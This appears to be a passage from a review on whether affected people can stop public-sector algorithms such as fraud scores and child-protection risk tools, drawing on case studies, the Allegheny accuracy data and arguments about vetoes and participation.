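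Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system. They distinguish such demands from participation and co-design, and observe that people often turn to confrontation when cooperative routes fail or do not exist. Four of the disputes ended within a year. In each, the harm was obvious, someone was clearly responsible, and the institution had an easy alternative. When British students protested in 2020 against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted, officials could go back to the grades teachers had given.

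Participants in a workshop held before a system exists can only predict harm. Opponents of facial recognition on the São Paulo metro had this difficulty, and the authorities also argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. Workshop participants can partly make up for the lack of evidence by pointing to similar systems that failed elsewhere. Redden and colleagues recommend requiring agencies to account publicly for such failures before they introduce a system.

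These three studies support one another less than independent studies would. Pi's team took some of its candidate cases from Johnson's 40, and several of the same disputes appear in Redden's list. All three teams also relied heavily on cases that had already attracted attention.

### Public scandals and quiet decisions

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, tried to avoid this problem by comparing two kinds of sample. The first came from a public database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a suspension, withdrawal or something similar, and the researchers kept the 91 in which an organisation had dropped an AI system. In 77 of these (85%), the organisation dropped the system after deployment.

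The second sample came from a survey of 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems. They described 12 systems that their organisations had dropped and five that went ahead but, in their view, should not have. The table shows how many cases in each sample involved each kind of reason.

| Reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
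| Stakeholder feedback | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development problems, such as poor data or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The paper's text gives slightly different totals for some of the database cases, including 48 for stakeholder feedback, but either figure is about half.

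The two samples differ mainly because of how cases get into them. Suppose public bodies drop 60 systems quietly before deployment and 10 after deployment, following a public row. If journalists and volunteers record two of the quiet cases and eight of the public ones, 80% of the recorded cases will have ended after deployment, compared with 14% of all cases. A project that stalls for lack of data harms nobody, so reporters have little reason to cover it, and the project team may not record why it stopped.

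The survey has a different bias, because its respondents were volunteers from professional networks and only a few worked in government. A data scientist who knows that the data were poor may not know that a minister was also worried about press coverage. One of the few systems in the survey with an obvious public purpose was a chatbot for people applying for public assistance. The respondent who described it blamed worries about misinformation and over-reliance, changed priorities, a long timetable, unclear measures of success and low use in a pilot, but mentioned no objections from applicants.

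Official explanations can also be incomplete. When Stanford University withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics said produced misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. A public body may similarly find it easier to admit that a system was too expensive than that its critics were right. Outside pressure may therefore have mattered more in some of Redden's 31 cases in which officials doubted a system's effectiveness.

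"Stakeholder feedback" is about equally common in both samples but refers to different things. In the database cases, it was mostly criticism on social media, by advocacy groups or by investigative journalists. These critics needed no invitation, and many were not affected by the system themselves. The 49% is therefore not evidence that consulting affected people leads organisations to drop systems half the time.

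In three of the survey's 12 dropped projects, respondents said that stakeholder engagement had produced advice not to build. All three ended while teams were still defining the problem. Two were tools for software engineers, so the stakeholders may have been colleagues. The third was meant to identify high-risk labour operations, and its developers also had no good way to measure what they wanted to predict. These cases suggest that invited participation can help to end a project early, but the survey answers do not show who the stakeholders were or how much their advice affected the decision.

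### St. Paul: organising outside the workshop

In St. Paul, Minnesota, opponents ended a plan for scoring children before officials put it into practice. In spring 2018 the city, Ramsey County and two school districts agreed to share data about children. A research organisation would use the data to find what predicted involvement with the juvenile justice system, so that agencies could offer help early. The system would have given children a risk score, according to Minnesota Women's Press' *When Data Is Misused*. Star Tribune's *Ramsey County's big data plans come under fire as profiling* (2019) reports that the city council, county board and St. Paul school board all approved the agreement unanimously.

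Mayor Melvin Carter told CBS News that race, ethnicity and postcode already predicted which children were most at risk with "an alarming degree of accuracy". He saw this as a reason to intervene sooner. For critics, it cast doubt on the data, since records of suspensions and police contact partly reflect how schools and police have treated children of colour. They also feared that the system would mark children as future criminals.

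Laura LaBlanc, a local resident, had tried to delay the school board's vote. She then contacted people who worked on education and juvenile justice, and they began to organise. The Coalition to Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm (2019) grew to more than 20 organisations and 35 other residents. It held a webinar and an all-day summit, and started work on a policy brief about other ways to help children.

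By early January 2019 the mayor, the school superintendent and the chair of the county board had paused the project to hear more from the public. On 28 January they dissolved the agreement. Nobody had yet used the data to build a model, so this was much closer to a decision not to build than Amsterdam's decision to end Smart Check after a live pilot.

Officials held a public engagement event before the votes, but this was not what stopped the plan. Star Tribune's *St. Paul area leaders nix data-sharing agreement* (2019) reported that Anne Barry, the public health director, later found it hard to see any relationship between what people had said there and the agreement. The listening sessions in 2019 were a response to the opposition and were due to continue into March, so the leaders decided before they were over. The sessions may still have helped to stop the plan, because Barry, who ran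 them, planned to recommend dropping the data analysis, saying, "Predictive analytics do not get us where we want to go."

The campaign also had some access to officials through the group Oyate Hotanin, whose "Tri-Chair" role put it in contact with city and county leaders while it worked to dissolve the agreement, according to the Bush Foundation's *Oyate Hotanin*. The opponents had learned of the plan early, and no existing service depended on it. Officials could also drop the data sharing and still aim to help children. The county attorney, whose office had led the project, said he would welcome a better way to do so without predictive analytics. In Detroit and Oakland, by contrast, organised opponents lost the votes on police technology that the police were already using and wanted to keep.

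The coalition did not get everything it wanted. It had asked for communities to be formal partners in whatever came next, but the leaders promised more engagement events. The leaders also still planned to share resources to identify families who needed help. Talaya Tolefree, an educator whose children had attended the city's schools, told the Star Tribune that parents and advocates were worried officials would ignore them.

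### Systems that come back

A vendor can keep selling a product to others after one public body drops it. As some cities ended their contracts with the predictive policing company PredPol, public records showed that dozens of others still had one. After Los Angeles stopped using the software, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced a slogan about prediction with "Data-Driven Community Policing". Another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property in 2023, and Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintained versions of the software.

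Public bodies also sometimes revive systems they have dropped. Malta stopped its Safe City video surveillance programme, then appointed a new board to oversee it years later. San Diego switched off its streetlight cameras and later replaced them. Chappidi and Singh's 91 cases exclude systems they knew had been revived, so their count does not show how often a decision to drop a system lasts. Many of the practitioners they surveyed expected their organisations to try again, for example when they had more time or staff.

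How easily a public body can revive a dropped algorithm depends partly on why it was dropped. More funding solves a budget shortfall, and new records may solve a lack of data, but neither would address a parent's objection to the county scoring families at all. If the project's records mention only technical problems, a new manager who has solved them may not know that anyone objected for other reasons.

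A legal ban offers more protection. Pittsburgh's pilot was already over when the city council voted, so the ban mainly affected future proposals. Michigan passed a law in 2017 requiring staff to assess unemployment fraud manually, after an automated system wrongly accused thousands of people. A council or legislature can repeal such a law, but would normally have to do so in public.

Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down the conditions for reviving a system they have dropped. If a benefits office dropped a fraud score after claimants rejected it, one condition should be consulting claimants again. Otherwise the conditions would become a list of technical tasks to finish before trying again.

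### Has a design workshop ever stopped a system?

None of these studies documents a public-sector algorithm that officials dropped mainly because of a design workshop. The closest example in Johnson's collection is from Missouri, where the state published a proposed formula for deciding who could get home care and invited comments before using it. Legal aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses to test the formula on 1,200 patients. They found logical errors and showed that it would severely cut care for a large group of people. Johnson and colleagues cite Missouri as an example of early public notice, which in some cases led public bodies to drop algorithms before they did any harm, but their case list does not record what happened to the formula. Even there, the state had asked for comments on a finished proposal, and the critics' influence came from testing it independently.

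More recent work has no clear counterexample either. Pandey and Saxena found no case in which good design alone had held a public body to account, and San Diego's vote against licence plate readers followed a public campaign. Mushkani's 2026 collection of 131 participatory projects labels each one as active, completed, a pilot or similar, but it has no label for projects that participants stopped and gives end dates for only 29.

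A workshop may well have stopped a public-sector algorithm without leaving a public record. If claimants at a workshop persuaded a benefits office not to buy a fraud-scoring system, the office would have nothing to enter in a public register and little reason to issue a press release, and researchers would have no model to evaluate. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that workshops cannot stop a system, but it does mean that nobody can cite past cases to promise participants that theirs will. Public registers could help settle the question if agencies also had to list the systems they had considered and rejected, their reasons, and any groups they had consulted.

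## Whether a participatory process can legitimately decide against building

Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop developing Smart Check, but the city continued. Whether the city did anything wrong depends on how much force such advice should have. On the weakest view, affected people may recommend against building a system, and officials should accept that recommendation as a legitimate result of the process. On a stronger view, the public body must respond to the recommendation with reasons. On the strongest view, the public body must follow the recommendation and not build the system.

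Benefit claimants know what a stopped payment does to a family. That is a good reason to let them say no in a workshop, but letting them overrule an elected city council needs a further argument. "Legitimate" can mean that the people who made a decision had the right to make it, or only that the public accepts the decision. These meanings are easy to confuse, but a workshop can win public acceptance for a system without giving anyone the right to decide on it.

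### Recommending against a system

Researchers who study how people use computers often end a paper with "implications for design". Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), argued that they should value the implication not to design just as much. They proposed three questions:

- Would a low-tech or non-technical approach work equally well?
- Would the technology do more harm than the situation it is supposed to improve?
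- Does the technology solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, instead of the actual problem?

One of Baumer and Silberman's examples is a handheld device for taking notes in church. Its intended users feared it would disturb the "inner stillness" of worship. The device's designers had made little of this finding, but Baumer and Silberman considered it important. For the third question, they give the example of a carbon calculator that compares two cars but does not include a bicycle as an option.

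Claimants could put the same questions to the benefits office that wants to score claims for error or fraud. A clearer form might prevent more mistakes than scoring would catch. Wrongly stopped payments might do more damage than the fraud. A model trained on past investigations predicts whom investigators will find suspicious, but the office's problem may be that nobody understands its rules. Claimants can answer much of this as well as any developer. Baumer and Silberman also told designers to keep building, and said they were not arguing against technology in general.

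The sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) proposed "informed refusal" as the counterpart of informed consent, since asking for consent is a formality if people cannot decline. On this view, claimants can object to a fraud score without having to design a better check. The analogy with medicine is limited, because a patient who refuses an operation does not stop anyone else from having it, whereas a group of claimants who reject a score reject it for every claimant, including those who would have preferred it to a suspicious caseworker. Letting individuals opt out would be closer to the medical case, but people committing fraud could then opt out too, which would make the check much less useful. The argument for informed refusal therefore supports a right to recommend against a system more clearly than a right to block one.

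Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, give a reason to start from no. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that predict something about a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. Most predictive risk models fit this description. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and web pages, they listed 47 examples and examined eight closely, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They argue that seven flaws recur and that better engineering cannot easily fix them:

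- An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A judge who sets higher bail because of a prediction may make reoffending more likely.
- The outcome in the records differs from what officials care about. One health programme used the cost of patients' care to represent their need for it.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the system will judge.
- Many events in a person's life are hard to predict by any method.
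- Adjusting the model does not remove the inequality behind different results for different groups.
- A proper way to contest decisions takes staff time, which eats into the promised savings.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the score.

Because these flaws are so common, Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate by default unless its developer can show how it avoids them. One of their cases shows why a developer's own claims are not enough. The vendor of a tool for predicting sepsis, used in hundreds of American hospitals, claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83 on a standard measure of how often a model ranks a true case above a false one, where chance would score 0.5. Independent researchers later measured 0.63. Under this default, a workshop could recommend against a risk model because its developer has not shown how it avoids these flaws, without having to prove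 that the model will do harm.

Claimants can assess a model for most of the seven flaws without much technical knowledge, which officials might say they lack. Parents and claimants have useful evidence, for example, about whether a recorded outcome stands for the right thing. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns this kind of problem into questions that a group can discuss before anyone builds a model.

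A better objection is that human judgement shares several of the flaws. A caseworker also makes predictions from incomplete records, and can be at least as hard to challenge. If only the algorithm has to be justified, human judgement is kept by default, and Amsterdam's caseworkers turned out to be biased too. A group that recommends against a system should therefore also consider what will happen without it. *Particip-AI* (2024), a framework for surveying the public, includes questions about the harms and benefits of developing a use of AI, and then about those of not developing it.

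### The argument from the alternative

Allegheny County asked two outside ethicists, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review its planned screening tool. In *Ethical Analysis* (Dare and Gambrill, 2017), they concluded that using the tool was appropriate if the county met certain conditions, and that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Their argument has four steps:

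1. Hotline staff already decide which reports to investigate, and will go on doing so without the tool.
2. The tool makes fewer errors than staff or older checklists.
3. Fewer errors mean fewer needless investigations and fewer children left in danger.
4. By declining the tool, the county would therefore accept harm it could have avoided.

They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against the most accurate instrument. If they are right, parents who vote against a score are choosing more mistakes, some of which will harm children.

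Dare and Gambrill attached conditions. The county had to train its staff, keep monitoring the tool, offer families services that worked, and not use the tool as an excuse to cut resources. They also preferred scoring a family after a report to scoring every child at birth, because a report gives officials some reason to look at the records. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017), the county agreed that it should judge the tool against existing practice. It did not consider consent a relevant concern, because hotline staff could already see all the data.

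The first step is sound, and anyone who opposes a system has to address it. But Dare and Gambrill say the comparison should be with "plausible alternatives", and existing practice is only one of these, along with options such as more hotline staff or cash for poor families. On this reading, their test is close to Baumer and Silberman's first question, which a county only half answers if it compares its tool only with what it already does.

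The third step depends on what an investigation does to a family. Dare and Gambrill accept that racial bias in the records is a serious problem for predictive policing, but worry less about it in child protection because a visit is meant to help. Most participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops opposed current risk models because they thought the models worsened existing problems in child protection, and some parents and workers said agencies punished families they should have supported. Whether investigations help or harm families is a factual dispute, and people who have been investigated know many of the relevant facts.

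#### Testing the accuracy claim

The second step needs data. The best-known figures come from Cheng and colleagues' 2022 study of the Allegheny tool, which reported a gap between Black and white children's investigation rates of 20 percentage points for the algorithm alone and 9 for workers' decisions. Later that year the county gave the researchers a corrected dataset, and they repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows the revised share of children sent for investigation, among reports that staff could turn down.

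| | Black children | White children | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The revision left the main finding almost unchanged, but it reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers no longer think either can be called more accurate, even at predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict. This weakens an argument that starts from the tool's superior accuracy.

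The figures are also easy to misuse as an argument against the tool. The workers whose gap was 7.1 had seen the tool's score, so comparing that gap with 17.9 shows what would happen if the county removed the workers, which it did not propose. A parent deciding whether the county should have the tool at all needs to compare the first two rows, where the gap shrank by 0.7 points, or about 9%.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) make this criticism in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* and call the tool-alone comparison "purely theoretical". Using records from 2010 to 2020, they compared how decisions about Black and white children changed after the tool was introduced, and found that the gap in investigation rates fell by 19%. Among children with the same score, it fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 46%. They disclose that two of the three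 researchers had built the tool. Their method assumes that the two groups' rates would have moved in parallel without the tool. They did not measure children's welfare, and they note that a smaller gap is not necessarily better for children.

#### A trial that measured harm to children

Two economists, Grimon and Mills (2025), ran a randomised trial of a similar tool with a child-protection agency elsewhere, reported in *Better Together?*. They used hospital records from Colorado and a sample of 4,681. For a random set of reported families, teams of about five social workers could look at a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. For the other families, the teams decided as usual. The teams were free to ignore the score, but consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

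Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated the same share of reports in both groups. This is much better evidence than a comparison of accuracy, because hospital admissions do not depend on the agency's past decisions. The trial also answers Wang and colleagues' first objection, because it tested whether the predictions led to better decisions.

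The trial gives less support to Dare and Gambrill's preference for the most accurate instrument. Workers did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills think it freed them from searching through a family's history to concentrate on what had changed, and they estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. Workers with the tool also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, but this result is less certain because Black children made up only 4% of the sample, or fewer than 200. Hospital records are also a poor measure of how a needless investigation affects a parent. The team that built the tool supported the trial, though the researchers registered their plans in advance.

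A group that rejects such a tool after this trial should have to explain why it would do so when the tool might prevent injuries to children. It might answer that the trial covered only one agency, and that its own agency has fewer staff or a worse record of removing children. But if every agency had permanently refused to build such a tool, the trial could not have taken place. This is a reason to let a public body reconsider a refusal when new evidence appears.

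#### Objections that accuracy does not answer

Better accuracy would win over people who oppose these systems only because they expect mistakes. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people from an online panel about ten kinds of AI. Each person considered five and said whether developers should create them. A system that would decide who is eligible for government programmes was among the four on which people disagreed most. The published averages imply that about 59 of the 100 people who considered it were in favour.

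Most people weighed benefits and drawbacks. But appeals to a rule, such as that a certain job needs a human being, were most common for the uses people liked least, appearing in 30% of the answers about an AI primary-school teacher. Someone who holds such a rule has an ethical argument, good or bad, against even the most accurate system. Fairness came up in about three-quarters of the answers about benefit eligibility, sometimes as a reason to support the system. One supporter thought it might be less biased than a person. Another participant would accept it if it only read and screened applications and left the decisions to people.

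Almost everyone named a condition that would change their mind, but this is weak evidence that few objections are absolute, because the survey asked people to complete a sentence with such a condition. The respondents were also members of the public, most of whom would never face the eligibility system. Among people asked about AI in professional jobs, those who often experienced discrimination were less willing to see it developed. A public body that relies on a general survey could therefore underestimate opposition among the people its system would score.

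Even if Dare and Gambrill are right about which option is best, they have not shown who should choose it. Officials can also be wrong about accuracy, as the corrected Allegheny figures show. Dare and Gambrill's argument does mean that whoever decides, whether a director approving the system or a workshop rejecting it, must compare the system with what would happen without it.

### Why officials owe an answer

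Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, base their argument on what political philosophers call domination, living under a power that others can use as they please. Their example is a benevolent dictator, whose subjects may be treated well but have no guarantee that this will last. Developers who can ignore or exclude the people they invite to participate hold the same kind of power on a smaller scale. Better facilitation does not change this, because participants still depend on the developers' goodwill.

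Maas and Moreno Inglés call for "participation teeth". They would require by law that an independent person or body join the design process, advise on whom to include, and check how developers treat what people say. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and show how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Maas and Moreno Inglés also say that real control would require being able to refuse a system altogether, but their detailed proposals do not provide for this. A developer could disclose that everyone opposed the system, explain why it disagreed, and proceed.

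Courts in some countries enforce part of this duty. English judges expect public bodies to consult people while plans can still change, and to consider the responses conscientiously. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Haringey, a London borough, had consulted unlawfully about reducing council tax relief for poorer residents. Haringey's leaflet implied there was no alternative, although the borough could have raised the tax, cut other services or used its reserves. A benefits office that asked claimants only how to word its letters, and implied that it had to use the score, might face a similar complaint.

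Pandey and Saxena doubt that making participation legally enforceable is enough. Compliance still has to be documented and checked, so officials will favour the kinds of participation that are easiest to document. This is a fair warning about badly written rules, but it does not defeat a rule that requires officials to state whether participants recommended against building the system and, if so, why the officials disagreed. Officials could not meet that requirement just by reporting how many meetings they held.

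The duty to answer objections takes little effort to meet, and it applies even if the group is not representative. A single claimant who notices that the score penalizes people for fleeing violence deserves an answer, because the objection is valid no matter who raises it. A right to block the system, however, depends on who is in the group and whom they can speak for.

### Who counts as affected

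The main argument for giving affected people a decisive say is the all-affected principle in democratic theory, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave a well-known version in 1970. By this principle, a citywide vote on whether to score claimants is troubling because most voters will never claim the benefit and so can impose a burden they will not bear.

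However, being affected by a decision does not always give someone a right to help make it. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but none of them has a right to take part in it. Similarly, a person who is defrauding the benefits office has a lot at stake in its fraud checks, but no obvious claim to help design them.

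Some theorists therefore give a say only to people whom a decision coerces. Benefit claimants and parents under investigation would qualify, because an agency can stop the claimants' payments or enter the parents' homes. But an agency does not coerce a child by failing to protect them, so this rule would exclude the person with the most to lose.

Robert Goodin (2007) pointed out that the principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who is in it. Suppose the benefits office invites housing claimants to discuss a score for housing claims, and they suggest checking disability claims instead. Disability claimants are now affected, but the office didn't invite them. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken strictly, would give a vote to anyone who might be affected by any possible decision, which is nearly everyone.

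Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey (2010) proposed giving people influence in proportion to their stake. Suppose 8,000 of a city's 100,000 adults claim the benefit. For the claimants to have as much influence as the other 92,000 adults, each claimant's vote must count 11.5 times as much as anyone else's. The others can therefore outvote the claimants if a claimant's stake is 10 times as large as theirs, but not if it is 13 times as large. Nobody can measure stakes that finely, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the result.

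Despite these difficulties, the principle is still useful for showing that a person the office will score has a stronger claim to be heard than a resident who has never heard of the benefit. But it does not establish that the claimants who came on Tuesday evening may decide for the rest.

### Objections to a binding "no"

The claimants who attend a workshop may not be typical of all claimants. Suppose 60% of all claimants would accept the score and 40% oppose it, and that opponents are three times as likely to volunteer. Two-thirds of the volunteers will then be opponents (3 × 40 = 120, against 60 who would accept it), and the workshop will reject a system that most claimants would accept. A workshop of 500 people recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

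Volunteers may still be right, because people who have suffered from a system have more reason to turn up and more to say about it. This is a good reason to listen to their arguments, but it doesn't make their vote representative of all claimants.

Elected officials have a mandate that the volunteers lack. They must also fund whatever the office does instead, and voters can remove them. But the people who buy these systems are often unelected managers. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check only when the pilot was about to start, and Detroit's police signed their facial recognition contract without a council vote. In such cases, an appeal to democratic authority supports holding a council vote, but it doesn't show that a manager may overrule claimants.

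The interests of people absent from the process pose a harder problem, especially in child protection. Stapleton and colleagues' workshops included many investigated parents but only one former foster child. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children first confirmed as victims in California between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that was not investigated. A veto would let parents, who are only one party to such cases, block a tool that might help the children.

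An agency cannot simply claim to speak for children, because it also has an interest in avoiding blame when a child dies. That interest may lead it to investigate too many families, and needless removals harm children too. A fairer process would add people who can speak from a child's side, such as adults whom an agency failed to protect as children or removed from their families without good cause. They would probably disagree with one another, but a group that included them would have more standing to reject a tool than a group of parents alone.

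*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) makes a more general case against broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that AI does not need its own democratic mandate, and that participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices behind the demand for it.

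The first of these objections is weaker for public-sector algorithms than for AI in general. As Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise it, Himmelreich holds that participation is worthwhile where there is coercive power, and that AI is coercive only in sectors that are already coercive, such as government and the courts. Child-protection agencies and benefits investigators belong to those sectors. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI coerces everyone, because people in modern societies cannot opt out of it. This stretches the meaning of coercion, but a parent facing an investigation is coerced even in the narrower sense.

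Himmelreich's point about duplication is more troubling for a binding workshop. If the city council can already reject a score, giving a second body the same power makes it less clear whom to blame for the result. The demands of participation also matter, since a single parent with two jobs is less able than a retired activist to attend five evening meetings. Pay and childcare reduce this difference but do not remove it.

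Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. One way to do this would be to require an office to publish its plans early, answer objections and get a vote from elected members before buying a score. So Himmelreich's argument counts against making a workshop's decision binding, but is compatible with a duty to respond to it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general that eight of their common arguments are misconceptions. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. That disagreement explains some of the dispute, because the burden of involving everyone in every decision about AI is no objection to giving claimants a say over one fraud score.

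### When taking part helps the system's promoters

Some critics doubt that affected people should take part at all unless they can stop the system. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2022) criticised participation-washing, in which an institution calls a process participatory although participants had no influence over the outcome. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) compared the danger to colonial rule, in which governments took over local structures of authority and used participation as a means of control.

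Consultation can do harm by making a plan more acceptable to the public. If a benefits office tells the city council only that it consulted claimants, council members who might have questioned the plan may assume that the difficult issues have already been discussed. Pandey and Saxena argue that consultation can be mistaken for consent in this way. If they are right, claimants who took part to oppose the score made it easier to approve, and would have done better not to take part.

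Whether this happens depends on how much a workshop impresses outsiders, which is hard to know. Participants in the WeBuildAI food-donation project mostly came to trust the organisation more, so taking part can change how people see an institution. But they had real influence over the model, and they were judging a process they had taken part in.

Staying away also has drawbacks. If no claimant comes, the office can say that nobody objected, and a harmful variable that a claimant would have spotted stays in the model. Amsterdam's Participation Council took a middle course by attending the meetings, objecting in writing and then withdrawing. The city therefore could not honestly present it as a supporter, and journalists could quote its letter three years later.

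Claimants can also set terms before the first session. They could ask the office to state how many participants opposed the system whenever it mentions the workshop in public, and to attach any statement that participants write. The city council would then read, for example, that 20 claimants took part and 12 of them recommended against scoring anyone, which would be hard to mistake for consent. If the office refuses these terms, claimants can decide whether to attend knowing that it may cite their participation without reporting their objections.

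### Reasons, delay, veto and random selection

Public bodies could give a "no" more force in several ways, which are not exclusive.

| Remedy | What it requires | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Officials publish an answer to each recommendation | Suits any group, however small | Officials can answer badly and carry on |
| Delaying vote | Officials wait for a fixed period before buying or building | Stops money from settling the question | Officials can wait it out |
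| Veto | Officials may not proceed without the group's agreement | Participants do not depend on goodwill | A few people may decide for many, including absent ones |
| Random selection | Officials draw the group by lot | Removes the bias of volunteering | Few of those chosen may be affected |

A duty to give reasons works only if somebody can reject a bad answer. Under a weak rule, the office could simply reply, "We have noted these concerns." A better rule would require the office to state which facts it disputes, what alternatives it compared, and what evidence would change its mind. Oakland's surveillance ordinance comes close to this, but it does not require the city council to explain why it thinks its advisers were wrong.

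With a delaying vote, a claimants' body could, for example, postpone a purchase for six months while the office tried a clearer form in one district. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year, so a six-month delay would have cost €1.2 million if the projection was right, though the pilot later gave reason to doubt it. In child protection, a child could be injured during the delay, which is a reason to keep it shorter. A delay is most useful when the office has a task to complete during it, because an office that only waits will probably make the same decision at the end.

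Only a veto would make the strongest claim true, and vetoes already work in some groups with a clear membership. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology to monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each and a neutral chair decides. Employees can elect a council because it is clear who they are. Benefit claimants could also elect a body, with the benefit office's records used to identify the voters, and that body would have a much better claim to a veto than a workshop would. An election would be harder to hold among parents under investigation, because the group changes every week, and it would still leave out their children.

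A city could give an elected claimants' body a veto that the city council could override by a two-thirds vote. In recent votes on licence plate readers, Oakland's council approved its contract by 7 votes to 1 against its privacy commission's advice, a large enough majority to override such a veto. San Diego's council voted 5–3 to keep its readers after its advisory board had recommended suspending their use, which would not have been enough. Council members might have voted differently under another rule, but these votes show that such a veto would matter mainly where the council is divided. It would also answer part of the objection about authority, because the council could still make the final decision.

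Random selection makes a group more representative but gives it no power, so it has to be combined with another remedy. Belgium's German-speaking Community has used citizens' assemblies drawn by lot since 2019, and its parliament must give reasons if it rejects a recommendation. For a fraud score, a city could draw the group by lot from claimants alone. This would remove most of the bias towards opponents in the earlier example, though some would return because people can decline the invitation. The group could say more credibly than the same number of volunteers that most claimants do not want the system.

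The right combination depends on who would be harmed by a mistaken "no". Where an office wants to score claimants to decide whom to check, most of the burden falls on claimants, and the case for giving them a veto that elected members can overrule is fairly strong. A mistaken veto would lose other residents some money. Where a tool might protect children who take no part in the process, requiring reasons and a short delay seems more defensible than giving parents a veto. If an agency only wants to offer a family childcare or a home visit, each family could decline to be scored, and no group would have to decide for the others.

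Each of these remedies also needs someone with the power to carry it out. A director of benefits can promise not to sign a contract before answering the claimants, but cannot bind a successor. A city council can write the promise into an ordinance, which lasts until a later council repeals it. Neither can refuse a system that national law requires, so claimants who oppose such a system would have to take their objection to the national legislature.
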